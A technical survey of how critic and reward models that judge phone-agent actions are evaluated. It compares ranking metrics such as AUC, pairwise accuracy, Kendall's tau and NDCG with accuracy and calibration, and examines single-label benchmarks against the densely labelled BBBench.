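# Testing whether reward and critic models rank well: single binary labels, dense candidate sets and graded quality levels

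## What critics are for, and how ranking is measured

A critic is a model that judges what another model, called the policy, proposes to say or do. Policies built on language models sample their output at random, so the same policy can give a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. A developer with a reliable critic can let the policy try several times and keep the best attempt.

A reward model plays much the same role for written answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines one as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number, with higher numbers for preferable responses to the same prompt. The definition doesn't specify how numbers for different prompts compare, and some of the measures below depend heavily on that comparison.

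A phone agent is a program that receives an instruction and a screenshot and proposes the next tap, swipe or typed text. Suppose the user wants airplane mode on and the phone shows the Settings menu. The policy proposes a tap. Before the phone executes it, the critic receives the instruction, the earlier steps, the screenshot and the proposed tap, and returns a score. In *GAIA*, a system for training such critics, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue for checking in advance because a single wrong tap can be irreversible and derail everything after it. Each possible tap is a candidate. The task and the current screen together form the context, which in phone work is called the page.

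### Best-of-N selection

The commonest way to use a critic at run time is best-of-N selection. The policy samples N candidates for the same page, eight in the case of *GAIA*. The critic scores each of them separately, and the phone executes the one with the highest score. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, write the last step as

a* = the candidate aᵢ with the largest score s(instruction, history, screen, aᵢ).

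If several candidates tie for the top score, the usual rule is to pick one of them at random, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) spells out. Selection can only return something the policy has sampled, so no critic helps on a page where all N proposals are bad. The same paper cites an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on how far selection can shift behaviour away from the policy's own, which for eight samples is about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. Raising N increases the expected score, but each extra sample adds less than the one before and takes as much compute to generate.

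### Three jobs for a score

A critic can accept or reject a single proposed action by comparing the action's score with a threshold. For this to work, a score of 0.5 has to mean roughly the same thing on every page. Otherwise the threshold will be too strict in one app and too lax in another.

Choosing among several candidates depends on their relative order within a prompt, not on the absolute calibration of their scores (Landesberg, 2026, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the condition formally: for any two responses, the one with the higher true value must also get the higher learned score. The learned score is then an increasing function of the true value, and any such function selects the same best sample.

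An ordinary reward model can rank answers to a prompt without giving scores that can be judged against a fixed cut-off. Developers often train these models on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore changes none of the predictions. Since the training data don't determine where zero lies, a fixed cut-off on such scores has no basis. Best-of-N selection is unaffected because adding a constant doesn't change which answer scores highest.

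In practice, developers mix the two. The *GAIA* critic returns "correct" or "wrong" with a probability, and the agent takes the accepted action with the highest probability. If the critic accepts none, the agent takes the first sample and ignores the ordering among the rejected candidates.

A critic's remaining job is to supply a training signal. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) explains that most intermediate steps on a phone come with no automatic sign of whether they helped. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the buttons and menus of a screen.) A critic can supply the missing signal by scoring each step. The critic in *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) rewarded a policy during training and also checked its actions afterwards.

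Training depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their sign. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues imagine two answers that people would prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice the gap, yet under a standard training objective, raw Bradley–Terry scores make the trained policy favour the slightly better answer by an extra factor of about 10. An increasing transformation that flattens the top of the scale reduces this factor to 1.01 without changing the order of the answers. Differences can also be too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when scores barely differ.

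### Five candidates on one page

Suppose the Settings page offers five candidates and a critic states the probability that each is right. These probabilities are invented, as are the candidates' quality levels, which run from 3 (best) to 0 (irrelevant).

| | Candidate | Level | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tap the "Airplane mode" switch | 3 | right | 0.8 |
| B | Open "Network & internet", which holds the same switch | 2 | right | 0.4 |
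| C | Tap the "Wi-Fi" switch | 1 | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | Open "Display" | 0 | wrong | 0.4 |
| E | Open "Wallpaper" | 0 | wrong | 0.1 |

Accuracy is the fraction of candidates that the critic correctly accepts or rejects. With a threshold of 0.5, the critic accepts A and C and rejects the rest. It is right about A, D and E, so its accuracy is 3/5, or 0.60. A critic that rejected every candidate would have the same accuracy.

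Several other measures count pairs. Take every pair of candidates in which one is better than the other, and let P be the number of pairs that the scores put in the right order, Q the number in the wrong order, and T the number with equal scores. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, sorts candidates only into right and wrong:

AUC = (P + ½T) / (P + Q + T).

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. *Evaluating user reputation in online rating systems* (2015) also states this convention. The page has two right candidates (A and B) and three wrong ones (C, D and E), which makes six pairs. A beats all three wrong candidates. B beats E, ties with D and loses to C. The AUC within this page is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75.

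Pairwise preference accuracy (PPA) applies the same formula to graded levels. It can cover every pair of unequal quality, although Sun, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, BBBench, restricts it to neighbouring levels. Here nine of the ten pairs are unequal, because D and E are equally useless. The critic orders seven pairs correctly, reverses B and C, and ties B and D, which counts as half. PPA is therefore 7.5/9, or 0.83, meaning the critic would choose the better action 83% of the time if given unequal pairs drawn at random from this page.

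Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from 1938, subtracts the wrongly ordered pairs from the rightly ordered ones. The common version, tau-b, also needs L, the number of pairs with equal quality but different scores:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + L)).

A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, 0 means there is no association, and −1 means one order reverses the other. On the page, L is 1, for D and E, and tau-b is (7 − 1)/√(9 × 9), or 0.67.

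All of these treat a mistake at the bottom of the list like a mistake at the top. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which *RankSHAP* (2024) traces to work by Järvelin and Kekäläinen in 2002, weights the top more:

DCG = the sum over ranks r of gain(r) / log₂(r + 1), and NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal order).

The gain is a number for the quality of the candidate at that rank. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) lists two common choices, the level itself and 2^level − 1. If the gain is the level itself, the ideal order scores 3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76. The critic's order is A, C, then B and D tied, then E. It scores 4.63 if B is placed ahead of D and 4.49 if D is placed ahead of B. Dividing by 4.76 gives an NDCG of 0.97 or 0.94, with an average of 0.96.

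That score is less impressive than it looks, because a random ordering of these five candidates has an expected NDCG of 0.74. On PPA and AUC, a random ordering would score 0.5, and on tau it would score near 0. The chance level of NDCG rises with longer lists. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that with the logarithmic discount, NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking function as the number of items grows, though it can still separate better rankers from worse ones. An NDCG score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for a random order on the same data.

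Calibration concerns the scores as probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain reading: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(right | score = p) = p for every p. To measure the shortfall they sort predictions into bins by score and compute

calibration error = the sum over bins of (share of all candidates in the bin) × |share right − mean score|.

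With one bin for scores up to 0.5 and another for scores above it, the low bin holds B, D and E, with a mean score of 0.30 and one of the three right. The high bin holds A and C, with a mean score of 0.70 and one of the two right. The error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.10. A real estimate needs far more than five candidates, but the arithmetic is the same.

Landesberg adds two measures tied directly to the choice. Top-1 accuracy is the share of contexts in which the critic's pick is the best candidate. Recovery is the gain over random choice that the critic secures, divided by the gain that perfect selection would secure:

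recovery = (critic's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick).

If the levels are treated as quality scores, recovery on the full page is 100%, because the critic ranks A first and its mistake over B and C doesn't affect the choice. But the order below the top also matters, because a policy does not always sample the best action. If it proposes only B, C, D and E, the agent turns off the Wi-Fi, and recovery drops to (1 − 0.75)/(2 − 0.75), or 20%.

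### Pooling pages together

AUC can also pool all contexts, comparing right candidates on one page with wrong candidates on another. The formula is the same, but the result also depends on how the critic's scores compare across pages. We can add a second page, where the agent has ended up in the wrong app and the policy proposes three actions, all wrong. If the critic scores each at 0.05, the pooled AUC rises from 0.75 to 10.5/12, or 0.88, although the critic's ordering has not improved on either page. If it scores each at 0.65, the pooled AUC falls to 0.63. Best-of-N picks A on the Settings page in every case.

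Landesberg splits each score into the average for its context and the candidate's deviation from that average. Pooled measures mix the two, but selection depends only on the deviations. For a gatekeeper, the pooled measure is the relevant one, because the same threshold has to work for every page, and a critic that gives 0.65 to three useless taps would let them through.

Recommendation researchers had the same problem with users instead of pages. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) proposes a group AUC, which computes AUC separately for each user and advertising position, drops groups in which every label is the same, and takes a weighted average of the rest. This method would drop the second of the two pages above and give 0.75. Readers cannot always tell which version a published figure uses. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found software libraries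 that report the per-user average as "AUC".

### What a change of scale does

Squaring every score gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01. The ranking stays the same because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. Replacing each score s with (1 + s)/2 also preserves the ranking, while raising every score above 0.5.

| Measure | s | s² | (1 + s)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
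| Calibration error, two bins | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| AUC within the page | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPA | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| NDCG, average over the tie | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Action selected | A | A | A |

The result holds for any strictly increasing transformation, because every measure in the lower part of the table depends only on which of two candidates scores higher. Accuracy is twice as high in the middle column as in the last, although the agent acts the same way in both. Squaring the scores improves accuracy but worsens calibration, so these two don't move together either.

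Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfident models, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities. This changes calibration but not classification accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. For a critic with two verdicts, accuracy stays the same because a score of 0.5 remains 0.5. Isotonic regression, which Guo and colleagues also describe, fits a step function and gives every candidate on the same step the same score. This may improve the probabilities, but it removes distinctions needed to select among candidates.

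Training can also be made independent of the reward's scale. *InfAlign* (2024) rescales each reward according to its rank among the rewards of the policy's own outputs for the same prompt, and proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the original reward gives the same result.

### Monotonic scores and ties

Scores are monotonic when they never put a lower-quality candidate above a higher-quality one for the same context. This is a relation between scores and true quality, whereas an increasing transformation relates one set of scores to another. The Settings page scores break this rule once, where the Wi-Fi switch (C) outscores the slower but valid route (B). Raising B's score from 0.4 to 0.7 makes the scores monotonic and brings PPA and NDCG to 1. Accuracy is still only 0.80 because C remains above the threshold, and tau-b is only 0.95 because the critic scores D above E although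 they have the same quality level.

Whether that last preference is an error depends on the purpose. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compare ways of testing automatic scores for machine translation, where two flawless translations are equally good. They argue for a pairwise accuracy over all pairs, which gives credit for putting a pair in the right order and for giving equal scores to equally good translations. With the original scores, the page would get 7/10 on that measure. For an agent that must tap something, preferring one of two equally useless actions does no harm, and PPA leaves such pairs out.

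When a judge ties unequal candidates for the top score, the expected quality of the selected answer falls. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, picking one at random gives an expected quality of about 0.74. PPA and AUC reflect this by giving a tie half credit, which is the average score from breaking it at random.

In the extreme case, a critic gives every candidate the same score. Its scores are monotonic by the wording above, since no worse candidate scores higher than a better one, so a useful test must require strictly higher scores for better levels. This critic's PPA is 0.5. Its tau-b is undefined (zero divided by zero), and Deutsch and colleagues warn that evaluators in practice drop such groups from the average, so a scorer can improve its result by tying candidates that are hard to rank. Its NDCG on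 the Settings page would be 0.74 if the software breaks ties at random. If the software instead keeps tied candidates in the order of the data file, and the file happens to list them from best to worst, the same critic gets a perfect 1.

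## Tests that label one action per screen

On the Settings page, all five candidates had labels. Published tests of computer-use critics usually label far fewer per page. Sun and colleagues compare BBBench with three earlier benchmarks: GUI-Critic-Test (1,188 samples), OS-Oracle (738) and UI-Genie (2,100). GUI-Critic-Test and OS-Oracle label one action per page as right or wrong, and UI-Genie labels two.

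### How developers built the three tests

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built GUI-Critic-Test to evaluate their critic, GUI-Critic-R1, on phones and websites. They took the right actions from public recordings of successful tasks. For the wrong ones, they ran open-source agents on the same screens and kept the proposed actions that failed a set of rules. They acknowledge that such rules can reject correct actions and that the recordings may contain mistakes. To clean the data, they asked GPT-4o to judge every sample and dropped those where it disagreed with the label. This filtering removes some bad labels but probably also some hard cases.

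In the test from *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 1,200 of the 2,100 samples (57%) concern the choice of a next action. Xiao and colleagues took 200 recorded actions from the test portion of each of three phone datasets and labelled them right. They paired each with a wrong action that their agent had proposed and a rule had rejected. The other 900 samples are whole attempts at a task. They made some of the failed attempts by cutting a successful recording short, splicing in steps from another task or adding steps after the end.

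To build OS-Critic Bench, the benchmark in *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave screenshots from five public datasets to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, and sampled one proposed action for each. Human experts then labelled an action right if it advanced the task, even if it differed from the recorded one. According to the paper's supplement, the benchmark has 438 phone, 152 desktop and 148 web items, half of them right and half wrong.

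| | GUI-Critic-Test | UI-Genie | OS-Critic Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 1,188 | 1,200 | 738 |
| Labelled actions per page | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source of right actions | recorded tasks | recorded tasks | model proposals |
| Source of wrong actions | agent proposals | agent proposals | model proposals |
| Who or what settles the label | recordings and rules, filtered by GPT-4o | recordings and rules | human experts |
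| Main measure | accuracy | F1 | accuracy and F1 |

The human labels are an advantage. Wu and colleagues also have some evidence against relying on GPT-4o. A critic they trained on wrong actions identified by GPT-4o had an accuracy of 55.4% on OS-Critic Bench, lower than the 58.3% of the model they started from. A critic trained on wrong actions they constructed by rule reached 60.0%.

Scores are modest on OS-Critic Bench, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Among the models Wu and colleagues tested in 2025, GPT-5 scored 68.2%, their own OS-Oracle-7B 68.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.6%, GPT-4o 62.2% and GUI-Critic-R1 59.5%.

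F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of accepted actions that are right, and recall is the share of right actions that the critic accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong actions, a critic that accepts everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. On OS-Critic Bench, GUI-Critic-R1's F1 is 68.8% and GPT-4o's is 67.4%, so neither does much better than accepting everything. UI-Genie's test set also has equal numbers of right and wrong actions. Xiao and colleagues report single-action F1 scores on it of 79.6% for their own reward model, 72.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68.1% for GPT-4o. If they computed F1 for the right actions, as is usual, GPT-4o's score is again close to the 67% from accepting everything.

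### Two critics with identical results

Sun and colleagues argue that a benchmark with one binary label per page cannot test ranking. For example, if two pages each have one right and one wrong action, and the test labels only the right action on page 1 and the wrong action on page 2, it cannot check whether a model ranks the right action above the wrong one on either page.

| | Label in the test | Critic A | Critic B |
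|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1, right action | right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Page 1, wrong action | none | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Page 2, right action | none | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Page 2, wrong action | wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both critics give the labelled right action 0.9 and the labelled wrong action 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, both have an accuracy of 100%. Their pooled AUC is 1, because the only labelled right action outscores the only labelled wrong one. But an agent choosing between the two actions on each page would be right both times with critic A and wrong both times with critic B.

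The argument holds for any number of pages with one label each and any critic whose scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, as long as every page also has at least one unlabelled action of the opposite kind to the labelled one. We can change the unlabelled scores so that a wrong action comes top on every page, or so that a right action does. Accuracy, F1, pooled AUC and calibration error stay the same because they use only the labelled scores. Statisticians call such a success rate unidentified, because every value from 0 to 100% is compatible with the same test result.

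A critic that ranks well can also fail such a test. Suppose critic C gives the right and wrong actions 0.4 and 0.3 on page 1, and 0.9 and 0.8 on page 2, but the test labels only the right action on page 1 and the wrong action on page 2. C's accuracy is zero because it rejects the labelled right action and accepts the labelled wrong one. Its pooled AUC is also zero because the right one has the lower score. Yet C would choose correctly on both pages, and it fails only because its scores are higher on page 2.

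UI-Genie's action pairs have labels for both the right and the wrong action, so one could count directly how often the critic scores the right one higher. F1 doesn't use the pairing, because it treats the two actions as separate items. With all four actions labelled, critic C would have an F1 of 0.5. So would a critic that gave the right and wrong actions 0.9 and 0.95 on page 1 and 0.3 and 0.4 on page 2, even though it ranks the wrong action first both times.

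Wu and colleagues score actions one at a time because a critic that compares two actions must prefer one, even if both are useless, whereas a critic that scores them separately can reject both. This is a fair argument about what a critic should output, but it doesn't settle how to test one, because an agent that uses separate scores to choose an action still relies on their order.

### One false favourite among 31

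Labelling every candidate would remove the ambiguity, but accuracy would still be a poor measure of how well a critic chooses an action. BBBench averages about 31 labelled candidates per page. On a page of that size with one right action, a critic could give the right action 0.9, 29 wrong ones 0.1 and the last wrong one 0.95. Its top choice would be wrong even though it classified 30 of the 31 candidates correctly, an accuracy of 97%.

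AUC within the page is also 0.97, since the right action beats 29 of 30 wrong ones. Because the right action ranks second, NDCG falls to 0.63 and top-1 accuracy is zero. A test that labelled just one candidate, drawn at random from this page, would catch the mistake once in 31 draws.

A wrong button that the critic ranks first does harm only if the policy proposes it, but a policy's errors are not random. Wang and colleagues, who built the GAIA critic, criticise earlier training sets for using random click positions as wrong actions, because these don't resemble the mistakes that real agents make. A wrong button that the critic scores highly may well be one that the policy is also likely to propose.

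### Degrees of right and wrong

Binary labels also leave out every comparison between two right actions or two wrong ones. On the Settings page, they leave out how the airplane-mode switch compares with the slower route through "Network & internet", and how the Wi-Fi switch compares with "Display" and "Wallpaper". If the critic swapped its scores for the airplane-mode switch and the slower route, AUC would stay the same, but the agent would take an extra step.

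This difference matters to Wanyan and colleagues, who want an agent to finish in as few steps as possible. In one of their examples, the critic points the agent to a quicker way of turning on Bluetooth. In another, a user asks the agent to rename an audio file and the agent is about to tap "delete". A binary label would put that tap in the same class as a pointless scroll. If every action the policy proposes is wrong, the critic's ranking of them determines whether the agent wastes a moment or deletes the file.

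*OS-Oracle* groups wrong actions into four kinds of failure, and *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes twelve. One is a tap meant for the right element that misses because its coordinates are off. Another is a precise tap on the wrong element, such as "Sign Up" instead of "Log In". These categories help developers build varied training examples. They don't indicate how bad each action is, so they don't rank the wrong actions either.

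### What happens when critics rank real proposals

*Bel*, published in November 2026, includes tests on single labelled steps and on sets of candidates for the same step. Its method selects among a policy's proposed actions. For each proposed tap, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a red circle on a copy of the screenshot and ask Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, whether the action is correct.

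The first tests of Jev used two parts of GUI-Critic-Test. On one, GUI-I, its accuracy was 73.5%. A rule based only on the kind of action, such as tapping, scrolling or typing, got 63.6% without using the instruction or the screen. It gives every tap the same verdict, so it can't choose between two buttons. Wanyan and colleagues took the right actions from recordings and the wrong ones from agents, so the two groups may contain different mixes of these kinds of action, which may explain why the rule does so well.

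The screenshot matters on GUI-I. When Fan and colleagues removed it, Jev's accuracy fell to 57.6%, below that of the simple rule. On the web part, GUI-W, Jev reached 81.8% with the screenshot and 70.8% without it. Wanyan and colleagues had reported 63.1% there for GUI-Critic-R1 and between 62.9% and 68.5% for proprietary models. Jev without the screenshot therefore scored higher than all of these critics did with it. On GUI-W, the instruction and the text of the action evidently contain a good deal of information about the label.

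Fan and colleagues then compared three scorers on the candidates that real policies propose. For each step, they took the policy's default action and eight random samples, merged near-duplicates and had every scorer rate the remaining candidates, 4.7 on average. They used steps from six datasets and kept those with at least one right and one wrong candidate. The table gives the results for the policy GUI-R1-3B. A tie counts as half in the first column, while in the second column it goes to the earlier candidate, and the default action comes first in the list.

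| Scorer | Right scored above wrong | Right one ranked first | Right above wrong, different action types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, as used in *Bel* | 71.0% | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted as a judge | 65.7% | 62.1% | 68.8% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 56.0% | 49.0% | 52.4% |

GUI-Critic-R1's 56.0% is six points above chance, a weak result for a model trained to judge actions. It scored 56.7% on candidates from a larger policy, GUI-R1-7B, and 63.1% on those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Jev and the Qwen judge scored higher for all three policies. The 49.0% is harder to interpret because a random pick often succeeds when several candidates on a step are right.

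Jev's results also show how pooled and within-page measures can differ. Its AUC over whole datasets is 0.76 on GUI-R1-3B's candidates and 0.78 on GUI-R1-7B's, while its share of correctly ordered pairs within a step falls from 71.0% to 69.5%. Judged by AUC alone, Jev would seem slightly better at telling right from wrong on the 7B model's candidates. Both changes are small, though, and could be partly due to differences in how the two figures combine the six datasets.

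These experiments don't show how much ranking ability goes with a given accuracy, because the accuracies come from GUI-Critic-Test and the orderings from six other datasets, with different screens and different sources of wrong actions. GUI-Critic-R1 also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Fan and colleagues use the probability of the word "Correct" in that verdict as its score. After reasoning that favours one verdict, this probability may be close to 0 or 1 and separate candidates poorly. Wanyan and colleagues designed the critic to give a verdict and advice, so they may not have optimised it for ranking.

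The labels for the six datasets also have faults. Each step has one recorded answer, and a proposal counts as right only if it matches. Opening "Network & internet" would count as wrong if the person in the recording had tapped the switch directly. A critic that ranked this route above a useless tap would get no credit, and one that ranked it above the recorded answer would lose a point. The matching can also be too loose. A tap counts as right if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded one, so on a crowded page a tap on the neighbouring button can count. Both faults make the comparison less reliable and probably lower a good scorer's figures. They apply to all three scorers, but may not affect each one equally.

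### What single labels measure well

Some agents never rank candidate actions. In the live trials of *OS-Oracle*, the critic accepts or rejects one proposed action, and the agent tries again up to three times after a rejection. A test that has the critic judge one action at a time closely matches this use. It also requires one threshold to work on every page, which a ranking test does not.

The live results partly agree with the benchmark. Wu and colleagues paired two agents with three critics on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks in an emulator, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. OS-Oracle-7B, the most accurate critic on OS-Critic Bench, gave the best result in all four combinations of agent and task set. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the agent, it raised success on AndroidWorld from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 29.4% for GUI-Critic-R1 and 24.0% for GPT-4o. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which the supplement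 describes as poor at using feedback, it raised success by only two points, and the other two critics made the agent worse. Of those two, GPT-4o was more accurate on the benchmark, but agents completed more tasks with GUI-Critic-R1 in three of the four combinations.

Labeling one action per screen also takes little work and lets a test cover many screens. With 738 labels, an annotator can cover 738 screens with one action each, or about 24 screens with 31 actions each. If a critic's mistakes depend mainly on the app or the layout, the wider sample gives a better estimate of its general reliability.

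High enough accuracy guarantees good choices if the critic classifies and ranks actions by the same score. A critic that classified every possible candidate correctly would score every right action above the threshold and every wrong one below it. All the right actions would therefore rank above the wrong ones, although the order among the right actions would still be unknown.

Short of perfection, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose that every page offers m candidates, at least one of them right, and that the critic misclassifies a share e of all candidates. A wrong choice can happen only on a page with at least one misclassified candidate. The share of such pages cannot exceed the average number of errors per page, so

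share of pages with a wrong choice ≤ m × e.

With 31 candidates and an accuracy of 97%, the right-hand side is about 0.93, which guarantees almost nothing. For the bound to limit wrong choices to 10% of pages, the critic would need an accuracy of 99.7% with 31 candidates, or 98.75% with eight. The critics on OS-Critic Bench have accuracies below 70%.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors fall on different pages and each one causes a wrong choice, so real critics can choose much better than it guarantees. It applies only if accuracy is measured over all the candidates the critic will rank, or over a random sample of them. Critic B in the two-page example classifies only two of the four actions correctly, and it passed because the test happened to label those two. Over many pages with randomly chosen labels, its accuracy would be near 50%. Even a random sample leaves some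 sampling error. A perfect score on 738 randomly drawn candidates is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of 0.4%, which allows wrong choices on up to 13% of pages with 31 candidates each.

Accuracy and ranking are related, but one does not determine the other. Jev was more accurate than GUI-Critic-R1 on GUI-Critic-Test and also ordered candidates better. Training on right-or-wrong labels can also produce a useful selector. When Wang and colleagues used their first GAIA critic to choose among eight proposals from UI-TARS-1.5, the share of correct steps on AndroidControl tasks rose from 55.8% to 64.5%. The critic had trained on other tasks from the same dataset, and the evaluation used the same kind of matching to recorded actions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

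UI-Genie's reward model has an F1 of 79.6%, but its benefit as a selector varied with the policy. Choosing among ten proposals, it raised the share of correct steps from 60.3% to 63.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only from 64.9% to 65.2% for the 7B version.

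## How BBBench labels every action on a screen

Sun and colleagues released BBBench in May 2026 to supply the labels that single-action tests leave out. It has 18,192 labelled candidates on 591 pages, an average of 30.78 per page. The pages come from 102 tasks in more than 50 Android apps.

### Where the screens and candidates come from

The screens come from *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark for phone agents that aims not to penalise them for taking a good route that differs from the recorded one. *MobiBench* collects 508 tasks in 66 apps from existing datasets and keeps each recorded route as the default. Two large language models listed other actions that might work on each screen, and human annotators removed mistakes and added valid actions the models had missed. Three annotators checked every step and decided by majority vote. This produced 12,339 valid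 actions on 4,173 screens, about three per screen.

The additional answers brought one agent's score much closer to human judgment. Im and colleagues ran the agent on a set of AndroidWorld tasks, and human judges found that it completed 32.3% of them. Scoring it against a single recorded route gave 16.2%, while MobiBench gave 34.0%.

MobiBench lists only valid actions, so Sun and colleagues had to add the wrong ones. They extracted buttons, links and text fields from each page's view hierarchy, the app's machine-readable list of what is on the screen. They also ran OmniParserV2, a program that detects such elements in the screenshot. Each element that responds to a tap became a candidate. They used rules to add actions that don't involve tapping an element, such as scrolling. They also sampled actions from a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to get hard negatives, or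 wrong actions that look plausible.

The mix of action types shows roughly what the rules added. Taps make up 72.6% of the candidates, or about 22 per page. Scrolls make up 13.2%, or about four per page, probably one in each direction. Going back, opening an app and declaring the task finished each make up 3.3%, or one per page. Typing makes up 3.8%, or slightly more than one per page.

### The four levels

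| Level | Rule | Example: "Buy a solid black sweater" | Candidates | Share | Per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (3) | advances the task by the most efficient route | tap "Buy Now" | 1,612 | 8.9% | 2.7 |
| Suboptimal (2) | advances the task with unnecessary steps | tap "Add to Cart" | 652 | 3.6% | 1.1 |
| Semantic Distractor (1) | doesn't advance the task but is related to it | tap the cart icon | 2,871 | 15.8% | 4.9 |
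| Unrelated Error (0) | has no logical connection to the task | go back | 13,057 | 71.8% | 22.1 |

Annotators assign each action a level by answering two questions. They first decide whether the action would advance the task. If so, they decide whether it follows the most efficient route. If not, they decide whether its target belongs to the same functional category as the instruction. For example, the cart belongs to the same category as an instruction to buy something.

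Three annotators labelled each candidate independently. All had at least three months' experience with this kind of data and had trained on 50 examples covering the four levels. Sun and colleagues describe the final label as a majority vote. But they also write that when the annotators disagreed, someone executed the action in an emulator and looked at the resulting screen, and a senior annotator then made the final decision. In effect, the three annotators decided the label only when they were unanimous.

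The replay has an advantage over the rules behind GUI-Critic-Test and UI-Genie, which compare an action with a recording, because it can show that an unrecorded route works. But it doesn't catch mistakes that all three annotators made, and someone still has to decide whether the new screen counts as progress.

Sun and colleagues' criterion is whether the action brings the agent "measurably closer to the goal state". The obvious measure is the smallest number of actions still needed. One action can reduce that number by at most one. Any action that does so is on a shortest route and therefore Optimal, so no action could be Suboptimal under this measure.

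On the Settings page from the earlier example, the airplane-mode switch is one tap away. It is still one tap away after the agent opens "Network & internet", and it would also be one tap away after a tap that did nothing. To label opening "Network & internet" Suboptimal and the tap that did nothing an error, annotators need a looser idea of progress, such as being on a route that a sensible person might take. That standard is reasonable, but annotators can't use an emulator to apply it.

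### A page with 36 candidates

Sun and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a page from the task "Open YouTube, search for OpenAI, and subscribe". The page has 36 candidates: two Optimal, six Suboptimal, four Semantic Distractors and 24 Unrelated Errors. They present it as typical, but 17% of its candidates are Suboptimal, compared with 3.6% across the benchmark.

The two Optimal candidates are a tap on the "Subscribe" button and a tap on its edge. Both labels are clearly right, since either tap would subscribe the user.

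One of the Suboptimal candidates is a tap on OpenAI's avatar, the channel's round picture. Whether this label is right depends on which screen the agent is on. Sun and colleagues call it OpenAI's channel page, but its candidates include a search bar and a button that clears the search, which fit a list of search results better. YouTube tells people that they can subscribe from the app's Home tab by tapping the channel icon below a video and then "Subscribe", and that they can also click a channel's name in search results and subscribe once they reach the channel. So tapping the avatar in search results probably adds one step, which would make the label right, but if the agent is already on the channel page, the tap probably gains nothing and should be labeled a Semantic Distractor.

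The channel's menu also has a Suboptimal label. Neither set of instructions mentions subscribing through a menu, so the label is correct only if this menu offers a way to subscribe. Opening it in the emulator would show whether it does.

Tapping the search bar or clearing the search counts as a Semantic Distractor. This follows from the rules because the instruction includes searching, but the agent has already done it. Sun and colleagues give a different reason, calling these "visually similar buttons on unrelated UI elements". But their rule is about function, and an element unrelated to the task should be an Unrelated Error.

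BBBench labels going back as an Unrelated Error. From a list of search results, going back might well return the agent to an earlier stage of the search, much as tapping the search bar would. The two actions could therefore have similar consequences even though their labels are one level apart.

On this page, the labels at the top of the scale are the most reliable. The middle labels depend on details of the app and on how annotators interpret "progress" and "related". Some comparisons between critics depend on these middle labels.

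### How complete the set is

Sun and colleagues write that the candidates exhaustively cover all feasible actions on a page. For taps, that depends on the two sources of elements. Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, tested OmniParser V2 on 201 phone screenshots in which 502 elements had labels. It found 48.9% of them. An element counted as found if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least half of the area they covered together. A badly drawn box can fail this test and still provide a usable place to tap, but the parser's boxes covered only 52.1% of the labelled area. (Sun and colleagues' reference for OmniParserV2 is to a text-reading system with the same name, but the job they describe is that of the screen parser.)

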